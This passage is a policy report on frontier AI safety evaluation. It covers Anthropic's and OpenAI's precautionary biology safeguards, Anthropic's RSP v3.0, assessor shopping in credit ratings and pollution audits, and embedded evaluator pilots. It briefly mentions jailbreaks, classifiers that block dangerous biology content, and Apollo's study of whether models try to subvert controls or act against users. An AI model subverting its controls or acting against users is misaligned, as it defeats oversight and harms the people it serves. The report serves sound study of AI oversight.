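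Little is known about whether developers make these choices selectively in safety tests. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the public was voting on them, whereas most safety tests run on a developer's own computers and leave no public trace. Some of the public record is evidence against selective stopping. OpenAI reported the jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex and kept testing Astra when it could have stopped at an earlier, more convenient finding. But a company can disclose some bad results and withhold others, and outsiders can't rule that out unless the company registers its tests in advance or lets an assessor inspect a full log of its runs.

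## Adding safeguards instead of settling what a model can do

A developer that can't show its model is safe, and doesn't want to wait for a trial, can treat the model as if it had crossed the capability threshold, apply the safeguards its framework calls for at that level, and release it. The developer then has to produce evidence mostly about whether the safeguards work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this for biological weapons, and Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 partly because of its difficulties with the approach.

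### When safeguards cost less than an answer

The invented uplift trial costs a developer $65 million, nearly all of it in sales lost while the launch is delayed. If there is a 60% chance that the results will be inconclusive, the developer's expected loss on an inconclusive trial is $39 million (60% of $65 million). If the safeguards would cost only $30 million in computing, staff time and lost customers, the developer is better off adding them and skipping the trial.

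This comparison makes the trial look better than it is, because even a conclusive result saves money only if it clears the model. If the trial has a 20% chance of clearing the model and a 20% chance of showing that it is dangerous, running the trial first costs $65 million plus an 80% chance of still having to pay for the safeguards, or $89 million on average. The trial saves money on average only if the safeguards cost more than $325 million, which is the cost of the trial divided by its chance of clearing the model.

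These figures apply if an inconclusive result obliges the developer to add the safeguards. If the developer instead expects an assessor to accept an inconclusive result, the trial would let it skip the safeguards 80% of the time, and the break-even cost falls to about $81 million. Unclear rules about how to treat inconclusive results can therefore make a developer less willing to take precautions.

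Adding safeguards first also makes a later trial cheaper, because the launch no longer waits for it. If the trial costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of letting the developer drop $30 million of safeguards, the expected saving is $6 million, so the trial is just worth running. But the possible saving shrinks as the developer spends money on the safeguards, and the developer soon has little financial reason to finish measuring what the model can do.

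### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), used to group safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 added protection against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed ASL-3 if it had reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below, so a model with inconclusive test results needed the added safeguards too.

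Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model required them but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks related to acquiring a virus, and it worried experts more in red-teaming. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after it released 3.7 Sonnet, partly to get practice before it needed them, so escaping an awkward result was not its only reason for choosing them.

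The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block content about a narrow range of dangerous biology. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. It reported that the classifiers could make jailbreaks much less successful with a moderate amount of extra computing, though testers had found a few that might work.

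Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2. Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the RSP, reported that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). By April 2026, Anthropic's policy was to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it had introduced provisionally, although it was still unclear whether the risk was high.

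The wording can also affect a company's other promises. If a promise is due when a model "reaches" a level, a company that treats the model as having reached that level, without concluding that it has, can argue that the promise isn't due yet. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether this distinction meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment in the case of Opus 4.

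### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached that level. In biology, it has continued to treat successive models as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for a coding model released that November, states that the company is "treating" the model as High, with the corresponding safeguards, as it did GPT-5.

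The model's biology scores would have supported either rating. It beat the median expert's 22.1% on a virology troubleshooting test but fell short of the median expert's 42% on correcting errors in published laboratory protocols. On questions about knowledge usually gained only through practice, it scored 77%, against an expert consensus of 80%. If OpenAI had counted the model's refusals as correct answers, the model would have beaten the experts there too.

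The model refused every prompt in a further test made up of long questions about making biological threats. This is some evidence that its refusal training works, but it doesn't show how well the model could have answered. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to test a version that doesn't refuse. Because the High safeguards were already in place, the result would probably not have changed the release.

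### Two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now judges its models against two biology thresholds, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), CB-1, the lower threshold, is the older threshold of significant help to people with basic technical training, now limited to chemical and biological weapons. CB-2, the higher one, covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, made by groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

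Anthropic has largely stopped disputing that its models reach the lower threshold. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. Successors tend to inherit this treatment, because a company can't easily argue that a more capable model needs less protection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, calls the inheritance automatic.

Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, but this has become harder. It judged that Mythos 5, a model from mid-2026, had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true if that help stops short of novel weapons, but the difference is small.

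Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 bases its finding that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Even so, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had already put on Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use. These safeguards resemble Anthropic's plan for CB-2, which was to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses.

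Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

Precaution at the lower threshold has therefore moved costly testing up a level. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, most of the CB-2 finding for that model depended on red-teaming in which experts and non-experts found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. People have to run those tests, and a company can't repeat them cheaply for every release.

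### Protection gained and knowledge lost

The clearest benefit of adding safeguards at release is that they protect the public from the first day, whatever a trial later finds. The trial by Hong and colleagues took about eight months from its first session to publication, and a dangerous model released without safeguards would have been available to everyone throughout. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported a possible case of misuse, in which Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. It is unclear from the incident how much the model helped them.

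Safeguards can also block researchers with harmless questions. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, while still barring work that could serve good or bad ends, such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right correction, but it is hard for outsiders to judge how far a company can safely loosen a safeguard without knowing how dangerous the model would be without it.

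The public also loses a baseline, because nobody can say how far a new model has gone past a threshold without knowing whether the previous one crossed it. Benchmark scores help only until models reach the maximum score. Changes to the thresholds make comparison even harder, and the contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes adding warning levels between the main thresholds, based on which bottlenecks in weapon-making a model removes. These would give developers something to measure between the main thresholds, provided the smaller steps were easier to tell apart than the large ones.

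### Thresholds with no affordable safeguards

Treating a model as dangerous works only if the developer can still release it. Suppose the safeguards for a higher threshold don't exist yet, so crossing it would cost the developer a $1 billion launch. A trial is now worth running, because a 20% chance of saving the launch is worth $200 million. But the trial still has a 60% chance of being inconclusive, and $1 billion would then depend on how the developer reads the result, compared with $30 million at the lower threshold.

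Anthropic expected to face this problem. Under the old RSP, people generally understood the higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time available without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leadership thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years.

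Declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

His admission of pressure is more credible than his claim about the decisions because it reflects badly on his employer, although it also supports the change he was arguing for. The claim about the decisions is a self-assessment, but it has some outside support. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but also wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for the next model.

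### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic published RSP 3.0 on 24 February 2026. To explain the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out more also gave ambiguous results, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

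Anthropic had been able to meet the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. The higher levels might be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the strictest standard of weight security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but this was harder when it wasn't sure whether its model was dangerous.

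The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. It keeps ASL-3 as a unilateral commitment and moves the harder safeguards into the recommendations. It also drops the implied promise to pause if Anthropic can't keep risks acceptably low, though it still commits the company to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors with a highly capable model.

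Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and some internal ones, with outside review in certain cases. The report sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that it met a required standard, as it did in its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards. It had also promised that once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It has dropped that promise. Karnofsky argues that a Risk Report is easier to write honestly than a safety case because the report only has to describe the risk, "whatever it is".

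Adding safeguards instead of settling what a model can do should reduce the pressure on staff to play down its capabilities, because a bad finding no longer threatens the launch. But it may also give them less reason to investigate those capabilities, including by paying for a trial that could rule out a bad finding.

### The critics' answer

Many critics objected more to the abandonment of the old policy than to the new one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that admitting the commitments would not hold was better than quietly breaking them later, but argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" but still wanted the company held to account. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them.

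In Anthropic's defense, the text always allowed revisions and included a clause for lowering safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that much of the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and said this showed poor judgement.

The objection that matters most for evidence comes from Mowshowitz, who argues that dangerous-capability tests were supposed to supply the "if" in an if-then commitment, but that a result no longer triggers a committed response. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

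In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they first viewed the policy negatively but became more positive. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted it would ever pause. Keeping the commitment and relying on the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

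Karnofsky's best evidence is ASL-3. The safeguards were demanding but practical, and the company adopted them without waiting for proof that they were required. That supports his view that commitments work best when a company can meet them. But it is one case, described by someone who helped to run it. It also doesn't answer Painter's worry, because the thresholds where an alarm matters most require safeguards that no company can yet put in place.

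## How firms in other industries find lenient assessors

In many industries, a firm chooses and pays the assessor who judges its evidence. Companies hire their own auditors, bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings, and car owners choose the garage that tests their exhaust. Illinois will let AI developers hire their own auditors too, but the best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from older industries.

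Assessor shopping means choosing or keeping an assessor in the hope of a favourable finding. A firm can collect several honest opinions and use the most favourable one, or it can look for an assessor who will give a more favourable opinion than they honestly hold to win the work. Economists often call this behaviour by assessors "catering".

### Picking the best of several honest opinions

Skreta and Veldkamp asked in 2009 why credit ratings had only recently become too generous, when issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their model, each agency's forecast of an asset's value is right on average, but the issuer can shop among the agencies for the most favourable one. They argue that ratings became too generous because assets grew more complex. Agencies nearly agree on the value of a simple asset, so shopping gains the issuer little. Honest forecasts differ more when an asset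 is complex, which puts the most favourable one further above the asset's true value.

An unclear evidence standard can lead honest assessors to different conclusions about the same product. Suppose, to use hypothetical numbers, that a product deserves a safety score of 50 and needs 60 for approval. Three assessors score it independently, and their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. On average, the highest of the three scores exceeds 50 by about 0.85 times the standard deviation of those errors.

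| Standard deviation of errors | Average of the best score | Chance that a single assessor approves | Chance that at least one of three approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.2 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 58.5 | 16% | 40% |

If a vaguer rule doubles the assessors' disagreement, the bias in the best score also doubles, from 4.2 points to 8.5, even if nobody cheats. Vaguer rules lead to more mistaken approvals even when the firm consults only one assessor, but shopping for assessors makes the problem much worse. Adding assessors increases the bias less than adding disagreement does. The best of ten opinions is too favourable by about 1.5 standard deviations, less than twice the bias from three.

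The calculation assumes that the assessors' errors are independent. Assessors who trained together or use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, so a firm gains less by shopping among them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves, but the mistake they share remains, as it does with similar benchmarks.

Shopping for an assessor, like repeating a test, works best when nobody else knows how many tries the firm had. A regulator that knew the firm had consulted three assessors could correct for the bias by subtracting 8.5 points from the best score. Asking for all three scores would be better, because their average has no upward bias and is more accurate than a single opinion.

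### Rewarding assessors who bend

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies that can lie. An agency studies an investment and gets a usually correct signal of whether it is good or bad. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. The agency's main reason to be honest is its reputation. If an investment it overrated defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on.

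The agency inflates the rating when the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. That cost is the chance that the investment is bad, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the future business the agency would lose. If those are 80%, 10% and $10 million, the expected cost is $800,000, so an agency with a fee of $500,000 stays honest. If an economic boom cuts the chance of default to 5%, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and the agency inflates the rating. Bolton and colleagues also expect more inflated ratings in booms because more investors then take ratings at face value, which makes a good rating worth more to the issuer.

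The model assumes that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat extreme. It is especially doubtful when the standard is vague, because an agency can defend a lenient rating as a reasonable reading of the rules. If that defence works half the time, the expected cost in the example falls from $800,000 to $400,000 even without a boom, and the agency inflates the rating. Ambiguity therefore helps a firm both by widening the range of opinions among honest assessors and by protecting dishonest ones from blame.

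In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for issuers that bring it more repeat business. They cite research by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies rated large issuers of complex securities more favourably.

More competition doesn't necessarily help either. Investors can be worse off with two honest agencies than with one, because the issuer has more chances to hide a bad rating from people who trust whatever they see. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The model also suggests that making every issuer buy and publish ratings from both agencies would give investors a second opinion without letting issuers shop for the better one.

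### Credit ratings before and during the boom

In 2013, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tried to distinguish shopping from catering in the ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into safer and riskier slices. Slices with the top AAA rating from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted more often than slices with only one AAA rating. If issuers had only been shopping among honest agencies, the slices with two should have been safer, because a missing rating could mean that the other agency would have given a lower one. The agencies also raised ratings beyond what their own models supported when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. This is good evidence of catering, although some issuers may have shopped as well.

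Fitch's share of ratings for ordinary corporate bonds rose from less than a tenth in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two established agencies, Moody's and S&P, responded to competition from Fitch between 1995 and 2006.

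Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one firm in five. The figure was about one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, and one in 17 for individual bonds. These are modest changes, but the ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, firms with speculative ("junk") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, compared with 2.2 times when it was high. Defaults do not seem to have become harder to predict in general, since accounting figures predicted them as well as before.

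Ratings shopping probably does not explain these results. Moody's and S&P rated almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the US public, whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer could not suppress a bad rating. (Issuers of CDOs could, because the agencies depended on them for information about the product.) Becker and Milbourn think competition made the agencies care less about their reputations. An honest agency gives up fees today to protect its future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits.

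Researchers still dispute whether competition caused the change, because Fitch did not enter industries at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition but tried to control for unobserved differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that assessors became lenient is much stronger for CDOs than for corporate bonds.

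### Exhaust tests, company accounts and food additives

Car owners have an even simpler interest than bond issuers, because most want a pass and have no use for an accurate measurement. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) analysed several million vehicle emissions tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage, so a reputation for strict testing brings it little business.

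Shopping can be harder to see in company accounts, because firms that change auditors after an unfavourable report often get another one. Changing auditors can still improve a firm's chances. If its current auditor has an 80% chance of repeating the criticism, the firm gains by moving to one with a 60% chance (invented figures), even though the new report will probably be unfavourable too. In a 2000 study of British companies, Lennox estimated what report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. The estimates showed that companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, and Lennox concluded that they were shopping successfully. That conclusion depends on how well the statistical model predicts these hypothetical reports.

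In the United States, the maker of a food additive can decide that the additive is "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Neltner and colleagues examined 451 such decisions that companies voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13%. Expert panels made the remaining 64%, and the manufacturer or its consultant chose every panel.

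Ten people each sat on at least 27 of these panels, and more than three quarters of the panels included at least one of them. Manufacturers may have kept returning to these experts because they were lenient, or because few people have the right training. Neltner and colleagues did not test whether the additives were safe, so their study shows how much freedom companies had to choose their assessors, but not how often an assessor's leniency changed the conclusion.

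### The Gujarat pollution audits

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Under strict formal rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and the work cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

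In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for some plants. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years and kept the rest under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, so these plants could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit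 and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that its audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of all plants were just below it, at three quarters of the limit or more. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

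The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. They also closed nearly 70% of the gap between the pollution levels auditors reported and those the back-checks found. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the treatment group still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the treatment plants. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. It also can't have come simply from auditors having more money to spend on their work, because that would have improved their reports in both groups.

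About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty control plants account for some of this gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11.

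The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of punishing extreme violations more harshly. Closure notices and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

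### Which part of the treatment worked

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues expected each part to depend on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. That reasoning is plausible, but they did not have enough plants to test it.

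The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from the effects of the other changes because the bonus started a year later. Pollution readings at plants in the treatment group fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants when the bonus began. Since nothing suggests that the plants suddenly became dirtier, the auditors had probably started reporting more honestly. This is weaker evidence than the main results because anything else that changed for the treatment group at the same time could also have caused the rise.

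Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks by themselves made auditors report more accurately. Late in the experiment, the researchers began back-checking control plants too, without warning the auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at control plants, where the plant still chose and paid them. These firms may have realised that inaccurate reports on control plants could now be caught too.

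### When assessors stay strict

Assessors don't always give clients what they want, even when the clients pay. According to Becker and Milbourn, Covitz and Harrison studied corporate bond ratings from 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann later looked for ratings shopping in the same market and found no support for it. Fitch's ratings tended to be higher than other agencies', but investors did not accept a lower return when a bond gained a higher rating from Fitch. Fitch's ratings also did not tend to be higher at the border between junk and investment grade, where a lenient rating would have helped the issuer most.

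Corporate bonds have two features that discourage issuers from shopping for lenient ratings, both of which CDOs lacked. The issuer can't suppress an unfavourable rating, and investors can check the agencies' work against published accounts. Competition also seems to do less harm when the people who rely on an opinion pay for it. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. A corporate bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, so a lenient agency's mistakes can take much longer to come to light.

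A second assessor can help even when the client pays. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings became more informative when S&P began rating insurance companies that had previously depended on a single agency. But *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016, found signs that the smaller agency DBRS used lenient ratings to enter the market. Ratings from the larger agencies, S&P and Moody's, were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. Greater regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

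Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, but this reward for a good reputation was not enough to keep most auditors honest. Legal liability could add pressure, but American rating agencies won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that ratings are free speech. Bolton and colleagues suggest that removing this protection would make agencies more truthful by raising the cost of a false rating.

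They also examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which issuers pay before they see the rating. In their model, this removes the agency's reward for inflating ratings, but an issuer can still withhold a bad rating unless the agency has to publish it. An agency that has already been paid also has less reason to work carefully, so someone has to check its methods.

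Auditors are much easier to check when the standard is clear. Gujarat's limits were numbers, so a back-check could show that an auditor's reading was false. Auditors there misled the regulator even under a clear rule, but an ambiguous rule would have made them harder to catch, because some of the difference between their readings and the back-checkers' would have been honest disagreement.

In the example with invented safety scores, an assessor might add 5 points to every score to please its clients. If honest errors have a standard deviation of 5, about eight back-checks are enough to distinguish the average gap from chance. If a vaguer rule doubles the standard deviation to 10, about 32 are needed. An assessor that reviews three products a year could then favour its clients for a decade before the pattern became clear, even with a back-check on every product.

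## Who assesses frontier AI models and who pays them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones appeared in different developers' system cards, and some took funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The count covers only what evaluators and funders disclose.

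### The assessors and their terms

Private assessors include METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which tests biological risk. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that dedicated evaluators employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. It puts METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, while the UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

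| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access and time | Publication | Do findings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators testing before release | The developer | Philanthropists and developers | Mostly ordinary use of the model, for days or a few weeks | Depends on a confidential contract | No |
| Government institutes | The developer agrees to the tests | Taxpayers | Sometimes deeper, including the model's written reasoning | Limited, with the UK institute sharing the most | No |
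| Evaluators working inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Varies (Transluce takes no fee) | Selected models and records, for six weeks to four months in two pilots | Evaluators publish, but OpenAI can request redactions | No |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER bill | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | Records, staff and systems on request | Reports go to the government and the developer together | They recommend fixes, and regulations would say when a fix is mandatory |

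Developers usually decide whether an outside test happens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined what twelve companies had promised. OpenAI's framework commits it to outside evaluation only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible.

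OpenAI has nonetheless used several assessors. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, it named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI has also published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers. Few such terms are public, so developers' arrangements are hard to compare.

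Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need fees from developers. They also have a different audience, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. But the institutes still depend on developers for early access, so they may have another reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

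### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, most outside evaluators never saw a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

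OpenAI announced its own pilots on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can read the raw reasoning of a few models, along with selected evaluations and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and pays for the computing, but Transluce accepts no fee.

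Transluce controls its report, although OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. It says its access is not comparable to that of an OpenAI employee.

Apollo Research has more time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information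 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

These rights to describe the limits are valuable, and Apollo seems to have used them already. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

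### Whether developers shop for assessors

The public record shows that developers choose their assessors, set much of the scope, often allow little time and have few suppliers to choose from. These conditions make it possible to shop for a lenient assessor, but nobody has publicly documented a frontier developer choosing an assessor for its leniency or dropping one over a harsh finding. Much the same conditions would exist at a company that wanted honest advice and had a launch date to meet.

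OpenAI's choices are some evidence against it shopping for favorable assessors. It published unwelcome findings about GPT-5.3-Codex from the UK institute and Apollo, and still picked Apollo for the November pilot. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge, but he calls all four assessors good picks. He is less sure that Goodfire's role counts as outside assessment. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the arrangement looks to him a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

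A developer that is unhappy with METR has few comparable organisations to turn to, which makes it harder to shop for an assessor. But each assessor also has few developers to work with, and Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. This is an inference from incentives, and it applies to unpaid assessors too. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI but hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

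Shopping for testers would also be difficult to detect. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so the public can't tell when it switches testers or what the previous ones found.

### Choosing the scope instead of the assessor

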